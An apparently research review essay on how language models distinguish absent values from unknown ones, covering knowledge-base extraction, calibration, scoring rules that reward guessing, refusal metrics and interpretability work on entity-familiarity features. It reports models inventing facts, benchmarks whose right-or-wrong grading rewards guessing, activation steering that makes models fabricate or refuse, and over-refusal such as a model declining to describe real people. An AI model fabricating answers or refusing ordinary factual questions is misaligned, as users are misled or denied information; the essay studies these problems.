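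Most of that large apparent improvement in recognising absent values came from giving empty answers more often. The published scores fit a rule that gives full precision to every empty answer and full recall for every person with no city on record. If that was the rule, the scores imply that 57 or 58 of the 100 people had no city on record. A program that always returned an empty list would then have had an F1 score of about 0.57, compared with the winner's 0.56.

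By the same arithmetic, the winner returned an empty list for nearly 80 people, about 29 of whom had a city on record. Its empty answers were therefore right about 63 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance would predict. Qwen3-8B did much better on land borders, where the winner's F1 was 0.89. To work out that a country has no neighbours, a model only needs to have learned that the country is an island, which texts often state.

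The Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction ran the fifth edition of the contest in 2026 and allowed larger open models. The rules make an empty list the correct answer for a person's city of death "if the person is still living or no city is known" (AKBC, 2026). A system can therefore score full marks without distinguishing an absent value (the person is alive) from an unknown one (the person has died, but the city is unrecorded).

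Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, built their entry around the same combined category. Their system used Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The prompt included an instruction, which they call an empty-set gate, to return an empty list if the property does not exist or there is not enough evidence for a value. For cities of death, the model first checks whether the person is alive and, if so, writes "ALIVE TODAY". For stock exchanges, it first checks whether the company is private.

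Removing the gate lowered the average F1 on the validation data from 0.65 to 0.57. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for cities of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchanges, because the model gave answers for subjects that had none.

The method also suggests a way around the chain-rule problem, which is to prompt for a positive fact that implies the absence, such as "alive" or "private", rather than prompt for a city and rely on "none" being the most probable answer. Writers record such facts, so a model can learn them as it learns other facts. But the system scored only 0.53 on cities of death in the final test. If the share of empty answers was about the same as in 2025, always returning an empty list would have scored slightly more.

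### Extracting everything a model contains

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) used the model's own answers to decide which facts to ask about. They started with one subject, such as Alan Turing, and asked a version of GPT-3 which relations applied to it. They then asked for the value of each relation, and repeated the process with the people and places in the answers.

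To reduce errors, researchers taught a language model to answer "Don't know", using its own mistakes as examples. If it named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, for instance, they could add the question about Clinton's children to the prompt with the answer "Don't know". The final prompt had five such examples and five with correct values. In a test on 20 subjects, this prompt raised precision from 77.5 to 82.9 per cent and lowered the average number of facts per subject from 12.5 to 10.2.

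All five questions that the prompt answered with "Don't know" had answers in Wikidata, so the prompt included examples of unknown values but no examples of values that do not exist. The program then left out any relation for which the model answered "Don't know". In the resulting graph, a person without children looks the same as a person whose children the model could not name.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million triples, entirely from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They prompted the model for all the facts about a subject at once, and told it to return an empty list if it did not know the subject or if the subject was not a named thing. The model returned an empty list for about half of the 5.8 million subjects.

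The prompt gave the model no equivalent of *novalue* to mark that a known subject has no value for a single property. The model could only omit a spouse or name one, and in the entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham it made one up. GPTKB has 318,000 triples about spouses, but only 8,000 of them also appear in the other direction, even though the reverse of any true spouse triple is also true.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked those gaps directly in a larger knowledge base made with GPT-4.1. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, they took 100 marriages for which the model had named one partner's spouse and asked it for the other partner's spouse. It returned the right person in 9 per cent of cases, gave an empty answer in 13 per cent, and invented someone in the rest. Assuming that the original statements were true, every one of these people had a spouse, so the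 empty answers were failures to recall a value. In a knowledge base, they could easily be mistaken for evidence that the person was single.

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) used the GPTKB prompt on newer models in September and October 2026. The subjects included 100 that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, for which the correct response was an empty list.

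| Model | Non-existent subjects with invented facts | Invented facts in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 91 of 100 | 617 |

GPT-5.4 correctly returned an empty list for 78 of the non-existent subjects, but it also did so for 32 of 100 real people, all of whom have Wikipedia articles. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to describe people. With equal numbers of real people and non-existent subjects, about 71 per cent of its empty lists would be for the non-existent ones. An empty list from GPT-5.4 is therefore some evidence that a subject does not exist, but far from proof.

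The number of empty lists also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 real subjects at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. The subjects and the model's parameters were the same, so most of the 90 empty lists did not even show that the model lacked the facts.

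## Calibration when the right answer may be that there is none

An empty answer from a model would be more useful if it came with a calibrated, or reliable, probability that no value exists. Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they give a 70 per cent chance of rain.

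A language model gives probabilities to texts, and many different texts can express one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by choosing a function *B* that sorts every possible reply *z* into a class *k*. The probability of a class is the sum over its replies:

π(*k*) = Σ P(*z* | question), over all *z* with *B*(*z*) = *k*.

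The model is calibrated with respect to *B* if, for every *p*, the most probable class is right in a fraction *p* of the questions where its probability is *p*. If *B* assigns both "He never married" and "There was no wife" to the class "none", their probabilities add up, and "none" can be the most probable class even when "Joan" is the most probable first word.

### Which answers belong in the set

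The result of a calibration test depends on which classes of answer *B* allows. Suppose a model answers questions about the wives of 100 men, of whom 60 married and 40 did not, and cannot distinguish the two groups. For each man, it assigns a probability of 48 per cent to one name, 40 per cent to "none" and 12 per cent to other names. If the top name is right for 48 of the 100 men, the model is calibrated.

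Suppose a researcher leaves "none" out of the set of answers and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The top name's probability rises to 80 per cent, but the name is still right for only 48 of the 100 men, so the model looks badly overconfident. If the researcher also drops the 40 unmarried men from the test, the top name is right for 48 of 60, or 80 per cent, and the model looks perfectly calibrated again. Good calibration on questions that all have an answer is therefore little evidence of good calibration on questions about people who may have no spouse.

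The set of possible answers to who Turing's wife was should include "none", because a man may never have married. It should not include "I don't know", because no fact about Turing's life could make that the correct answer. Saying "I don't know" is a decision not to answer, made after looking at the probabilities of the possible answers. A language model also gives those words some probability, but in a base model that mostly reflects how often people write them in similar contexts.

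### Scoring names, denials and abstentions

Whether to answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold that the question states openly. An answer with probability *p* of being right has the expected score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

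In an invented example, the most likely name for an obscure clerk's wife has a probability of 10 per cent, and the other 90 per cent is spread over many other names. The most likely name for Turing's wife also has 10 per cent, but "none" has 80 per cent and other names share the last 10. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The most likely name therefore has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 for either man, while "none" has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for Turing.

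| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Top name, either man | "None", Turing | Best reply, clerk | Best reply, Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Guess a name | He had no wife |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | I don't know | He had no wife |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 | I don't know | He had no wife |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 | I don't know | I don't know |

Software that used only the top name would treat the two men alike and abstain on both at *t* = 0.75, withholding an answer for Turing that is probably right. At *t* = 0.9, abstaining is best for both, because even an 80 per cent chance is too low.

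The rule rewards a denial only if the answer key includes "none" and the grader counts a denial as an answer, not as an abstention.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even when the training data contain none, and that the usual tests then reward models for continuing to make them. For the pretraining claim, they compare writing a valid response with the easier task of recognising one.

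Let *V* be the set of valid responses and *E* the set of plausible errors. The recognition test mixes the two equally: half its items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test if a researcher counts a response as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

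error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The proof covers the two possible mistakes in the recognition test. If the model accepts a false response, it has given that response a probability above 1/|*E*| and will write it at least that often. The response makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects valid responses, it has given them too little probability. But a calibrated model gives the rejected responses, taken together, about the right total probability. The valid ones together have a probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, since each has at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest of the total must go to errors.

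The term δ measures how far the model is from calibration at this one cut-off. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted responses together would improve the model's fit to its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence of a related form of calibration. They sampled 50 replies per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The answers in these datasets are values, so the study gives no direct evidence about the probability of "none".

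For a birthday that never appears in the training data, no method can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The recognition error is then close to one half, and the bound implies that nearly every date the model writes will be wrong.

### Facts that appear once

A developer rarely knows which facts are missing from the training data, but can estimate their share using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the fraction of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new.

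Kalai and colleagues apply this to a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question *c* has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of possible answers, all equally likely and independent of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" is always valid too. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

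error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*ᶜ| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E*ᶜ| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a 20 per cent singleton rate for birthdays should lead to errors on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the correction terms. With them included, the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8 per cent with a million training examples and about 18 per cent with a hundred million. They also show that a calibrated model's error rate can be close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher in this simplified setting.

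### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain on such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors a 5 or 6.

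An example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, shows that the grading method can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2.

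### Does the argument cover "none"?

The comparison between writing and recognising covers questions whose right answer is that there is none. The proof makes no assumption about what the valid responses say, so "He never married" can be in *V*, the set of valid responses, and every woman's name in *E*, the set of errors. But the comparison gives no useful bound for "Did Turing ever marry?" That question has two valid responses, "no" and "I don't know", and only one wrong answer, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2, which is large enough to cancel any possible recognition error.

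The bound for facts that appear once fits this case less well, because it assumes that all possible answers are equally likely. Under that assumption, adding "none" to a list of 1,000 possible wives would make it the right answer for one man in 1,001, but many men never marry.

Suppose instead that 40 per cent of the men missing from the training data never married. A calibrated model that has no other information about them will answer "none" 40 per cent of the time. Out of 100 replies, about 16 will be correct denials, 24 will be false denials, and nearly all of the 60 names will be wrong. The error rate for these men falls from almost 100 per cent to 84. This weakens the bound but does not remove it, since a singleton rate of 20 per cent would still imply roughly 17 per cent errors.

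An earlier result has a similar limit. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that, in a setting without questions or abstention, even ideal training data do not prevent a calibrated model from stating falsehoods. According to *Innovation* (2026), which restates the proof, one version allows an unseen statement's chance of being true to differ from the average by up to a factor of *r*. In the example above, "he had no wife" is about 400 times as likely to be true as the average statement on the list, so *r* would have to be at least 400.

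Absences also follow patterns, which the simplified world rules out. A model can learn that islands have no land borders and that monks rarely have wives, and so answer correctly about cases it never saw. But writers seldom mention that someone had no spouse, though users may well ask about one. Kalai and colleagues assume that training examples and users' questions come from the same distribution. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

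Right-or-wrong grading affects denials differently from abstentions. If the answer key includes "none" for some questions, a correct denial earns the full point, and the best strategy is to deny whenever "none" is the most probable answer, even if its probability is only 15 per cent. If every question in a benchmark has an answer other than "none", a denial always scores zero. Tuning a model on such a benchmark would discourage it from saying "he never married" as well as "I don't know".

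### Objections and replies

In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They are replying to people who have read results of this kind as proof that it is. The paper's example is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program makes no errors, but it is a poor model of human text, so δ is large. The bound applies to models that imitate their training data closely. Base models do this, but chatbots don't have to.

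Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, doubt that missing facts fully explain hallucination, since models also make confident errors when they are free to abstain. They adopt the closed-world assumption, so every claim that was not in the training data counts as false and the model only has to remember which claims were there. They prove that, when memory is limited and true claims are rare among plausible ones, the most memory-efficient solution gives the same high confidence to all true claims and a fraction *q* of the false ones, and zero confidence to the rest. With *b* bits of memory per fact, *q* is 2⁻ᵇ.

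This is a serious problem for the advice to abstain when uncertain, because no confidence threshold can separate those false claims from the true ones. It matters even more for absent values, where every candidate has to be rejected. With 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,000 passes as true, so if there are 1,000 candidates for Turing's wife, the chance that at least one passes is about 62 per cent. Concluding that he had no wife by rejecting every candidate therefore takes a lot of memory. Storing the single statement that he never married should take about as much memory as any other fact, but it would not by itself lower the confidence in the false names.

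Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on 15,145 random strings of letters, where some false strings scored as high as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers, and its trade-off between memory and errors came within 14 to 22 per cent of the theoretical optimum. The letter strings and identity numbers had no pattern to learn. Real book numbers begin with publishers' prefixes, but Guo and Li gave the false numbers similar ones, so the prefixes did little to help the model tell true from false. Whether someone married is partly predictable from other facts, so the theory probably overstates the difficulty there.

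Another objection is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and call their own division of replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". They defend stated penalties as a practical way to make grading fair, since a model otherwise has no information about how heavily errors count. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search finds nothing.

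### Measuring refusal against knowledge

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate just by telling the model to be cautious, so a high rate does not show that the model refuses the right questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu et al., 2025) therefore measures whether a model refuses more often on the questions it would get wrong. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability of refusing a question and the probability of answering it wrongly. A value of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that the two probabilities are unrelated.

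Researchers can estimate the index by running a test twice. The model may refuse questions in the first run, but must answer those questions in the second. Suppose it refuses 30 of 100 questions, gets 25 of those wrong when forced to answer, and gets 30 of the other 70 wrong. With 55 errors in total, about 16 or 17 of the 30 refused questions would be wrong if refusals had nothing to do with knowledge, so 25 shows a real connection between the two. A statistical model converts these counts into a correlation.

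Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. When they changed the instructions to make models more or less cautious, the index varied much less than accuracy or refusal rates did. It agreed well with a more compute-intensive estimate that sampled 100 replies per question. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences between models, and the developer mattered more. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their accuracy predicted, while Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse.

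The average index for five open models was 0.48 on Wikipedia questions but 0.32 when the test included passages that did not contain the answer. Pan and colleagues conclude that models refuse less reliably when the answer is unavailable. The comparison is indirect because the unanswerable questions had no correct answers to grade against, so the researchers had to mix them with an equal number of Wikipedia questions.

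The same difficulty arises with absent values. The second run forces the model to answer, and if the answer key has no entry for "none", every answer about Turing's wife is wrong. A model that replied "He never married" could then get credit for a well-placed refusal, as if it had said "I don't know". With "none" in the key, the index would work, but it would still measure only how well-placed a model's refusals are.

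### Calibration in 2026

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
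| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold would average zero or more. Kalai and colleagues call answering this way "behavioral calibration", and it doesn't require the model to state probabilities.

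Part of the overconfidence may come from the later stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were often overconfident where base models were not. In a comparison of three versions of one model, tuning on preferences between answers harmed calibration a lot more than tuning on example answers, which had little effect.

Other tests require models to state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A model can be well calibrated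 on such a test and still fabricate often, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts on much harder material. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and gave each a probability of success. The researchers removed 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the remaining 87. When a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher forecast about 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. These forecasts estimate the chance that the model will find either a proof or a disproof, not the chance that the conjecture is false. Similarly, a model's confidence that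 it can answer a question about someone's wife does not indicate whether that person had a wife.

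## Recognising whether a subject is known

To answer a question about a man's wife, a language model has to recall facts about him, which it can do only if it has learned about him. Researchers have found signals inside several models that track whether a name is familiar. By changing these signals, they have made models refuse questions about famous athletes and invent biographies for people who do not exist.

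### From a name to an answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied recognition in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", it arrives at a name in roughly four steps:

1. Early layers combine the tokens of the title, so that the activations at its last token represent the whole title.
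2. By the middle layers, the activations at that token also indicate whether the title is familiar.
3. In later layers, attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) move facts about the film to the end of the sentence.
4. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the activations there.

For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads raises the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The heads attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones.

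Ferrando and colleagues sorted subjects into known and unknown by having the models complete sentences about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. All the subjects came from Wikidata, so an "unknown" subject was normally something real that the model had not learned about.

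### Finding the signal with sparse autoencoders

In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the activations at one token consist of 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites them as a sum of a few parts that are easier to interpret. It has a large dictionary of directions *d*ⱼ, and it approximates the activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

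where *b* is a constant and *a*ⱼ is the strength of direction *j*. Its training penalises both errors in the approximation and the number of strengths above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these dictionary entries latents or features, and can often work out what one represents from the texts that activate it.

For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracted the share of known names that did. They calculated this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked latents by the lowest of the four scores, so a latent had to separate unknown from known names in all four types to rank high. The top-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the top latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names is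 active on the correct versions. An informal follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found entity features that several languages share.

On ordinary web text, the latents' activity had almost no correlation with the probability of the token, at most 0.07. This suggests that they don't just respond to improbable sequences of tokens, which unfamiliar names often are.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown-name latent was active for 53 to 76 per cent of them and the known-name latent for 6 to 22 per cent. This fits the idea that the latents track what a model has learned. All of these songs exist, so the unknown-name latent does not detect non-existence.

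### Steering a model towards refusal or fabrication

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added one of the directions to the activations while the model was processing a question:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*.

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. They used α values of 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the original activations.

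Steering the smaller Gemma 2 chat model with the unknown-name direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-name direction had the opposite effect. The model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, though it had declined to answer without steering. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals.

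The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the chat training that teaches refusal. Their directions still affected refusal in the chat model, which suggests that chat training connected refusal to a signal already in the base model. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model. In Llama 3.1, the unknown-name direction increased refusals but the known-name direction did not reduce them.

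The smaller Gemma 2 model's refusals about Leo Barnhorst did not deny that he existed or had a birthplace, so they were closer to "I do not know" than to "there is none". Barnhorst was a real American basketball player of the early 1950s, but the model had not learned about him and gave his birthplace as Berlin. With α at 200, it replied that it had no access to personal details such as birthplaces. At 400, it said it could not find any information about such a player, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling.

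### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In their account, the model refuses to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the prompt is formatted as a chat. Unfamiliar names activate these features further. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model then answers.

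Their example of an unfamiliar name was Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, without the chat format, it continued with pickleball. When they asked in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the features for known names suppressed the "can't answer" group and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

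The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but does not know the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused instead. It refused without intervention when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

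This account is probably incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

### Whether models rely on these signals

Steering this strong could change a model's behaviour through pathways it does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this for the two Gemma 2 latents. They reproduced the original effect, in which steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown subjects from 33 to 79 per cent. On 400 new questions, they then changed the unknown-name latent only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, when they set the latent near the top of its natural range, and by 12 points when they set it to the much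 higher value that steering produces.

Che and Li also swapped the latent's values within 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. The model abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unknown subjects. Copying the latent's value from the unknown subject to the known one reproduced 12 per cent of that gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7 per cent. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

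Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The model's accuracy was 11 points higher when the question used the more common name. Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name latent recovered none of it. Most of the information at that token that matters for the answer is therefore outside this latent.

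These results are strong evidence against the idea that the two latents mainly determine whether a model answers or refuses. They are weaker evidence against a role for familiarity in general, because Che and Li changed one token at one layer, and a model may carry the same information elsewhere. When they tested a direction for refusing instructions as a comparison, an edit at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing the direction everywhere lowered them by 45. The effect Ferrando and colleagues got by removing a direction from the whole model may therefore still be real.

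Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between detecting and refusing. In the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from 50 about real ones. But steering with a direction that separated the two groups made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A direction built from words that often begin a refusal had a stronger effect, and it was nearly perpendicular to the directions that detected invented names.

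Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, had more success with Gemma-4-12B, a newer model. Steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known Polish athletes from 24 to 100 per cent, and lowered them from 73 per cent to zero for obscure and invented ones. The added vector was about 13 to 39 per cent as long as the activations, far less than in the original study. However, Brzezinka added it at every token and used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. The experiment shows that familiarity can control refusal in this model, but doesn't establish that it normally does so.

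Some refusals seem to depend little on the subject's name. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It refused 147, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about later events mentioned a year, so the model was probably reacting to the date. Steering its activations towards refusal usually changed how the reply began, but only about a third of those replies were refusals. Forcing the same opening words without steering worked equally well.

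### Obscure names and invented ones

A familiarity signal is not a good test of existence, because models are not familiar with everything real. A model can represent an obscure person and an invented one in much the same way. Galeone and colleagues found that one of their detectors for invented names also separated common real names from obscure real ones almost perfectly.

Brzezinka studied this with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranging from famous to obscure, and 240 invented names with a similar number of tokens. Probes on the largest model from each of four families separated real names from invented ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored up to 0.79, so part of the probes' success may come from how the invented names look. In the two families adapted to Polish,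 the familiarity score was also higher for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more visits.

Refusals were a much worse guide to whether a model recognised a name. Three of the four model families never refused, even though their activations differed between real and invented names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measured how well models recognise real people, similarly found that some models declined to answer questions about little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography.

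A refusal from Gemma-4-12B is poor evidence that a person does not exist. The model refused 81 per cent of questions about obscure real athletes and 64 per cent of those about invented ones. With only 42 athletes in each group, the difference could be due to chance. But at these rates, if a user asked about equal numbers of both, about 56 per cent of the refusals would concern real people. In the larger dataset, the model refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about cities.

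### Why some answers are easier to invent

A model may refuse one question about an unfamiliar name and answer another. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends partly on the relation in the question. They created SyntHal, a set of questions about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. One question is about the constellation of the star Bolo-03459, and another is about the chief executive of Dalete Systems. They counted any specific answer as a fabrication.

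They then measured how well a simple rule could predict the answers to each relation for real subjects. Let **s** be a model's activations for a subject and **o** its activations for the correct answer. Using three quarters of the real pairs, they fitted an affine map, which multiplies **s** by a matrix *W* and adds a constant **b**:

**ô** = *W***s** + **b**.

On the remaining pairs, they checked how much closer the prediction **ô** was to the answer than the subject had been:

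Δcos = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)].

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a high Δcos means one map works well for the whole relation. Lu and colleagues call such relations linear. Δcos was 0.92 for constellations and 0.62 for chief executives.

In all four models tested, fabrication was more common for more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model has a general way to get from a star to a constellation. This mapping can turn even an unfamiliar star name into something close to the names of constellations, so the model has a plausible answer available, such as Scorpius. No comparable rule connects a company's name to its chief executive, so the model needs to have learned the specific fact and is more likely to refuse if it hasn't. It can still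 make up a person, as one model did when it named "Golan Vekstein" as the head of Dalete Systems.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Nobody changed how linear a relation was inside a model to see whether fabrication changed, and each correlation rests on 15 relations. A simpler explanation is the number of possible answers, since there are only 88 constellations but almost any name could belong to a chief executive. Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out with six sets of statistical controls for the variety of real answers. The link between linearity and fabrication remained significant with five of them, but not when they controlled for the effective number of different answers (*p* = 0.09). The size of the answer set could therefore explain a good part of the result.

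The instructions also made a large difference. In the main test, the models had to answer with a single short phrase, which discourages explanations. Lu and colleagues repeated the test without that instruction, and again telling the models to reply "I don't know" unless they knew the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that led to a fabrication.

| Model | Short phrase required | No instruction | Answer only if known |
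|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 26.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 | 27.2 | 0 |

The last instruction removed nearly all fabrications. But every subject in SyntHal is made up, so the test cannot measure how often the same instruction would make a model refuse questions about real subjects. The judge counted "There is no such company" and "I don't know" as refusals.

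### Familiar people with no spouse

Alan Turing is famous, so any model that has learned about him will treat his name as familiar whether the question is about his mother or about a wife he never had. The third column of the table shows what the signals described above would favour if nothing else influenced the answer.

| Question | Is the name familiar? | Favoured response | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
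| Who was Turing's mother? | Yes | Give a name | Sara Turing |
| Who was Turing's wife? | Yes | Give a name | He had none |
| Where was Leo Barnhorst born? | No, for Gemma 2 | Refuse | A real place that the model has not learned |
| Where was Wilson Brown born? | No | Refuse | There is no such player |

Familiarity can only help determine whether a model is likely to have learned anything about the subject. It does not distinguish Turing's mother from his nonexistent wife, or Barnhorst from Brown.

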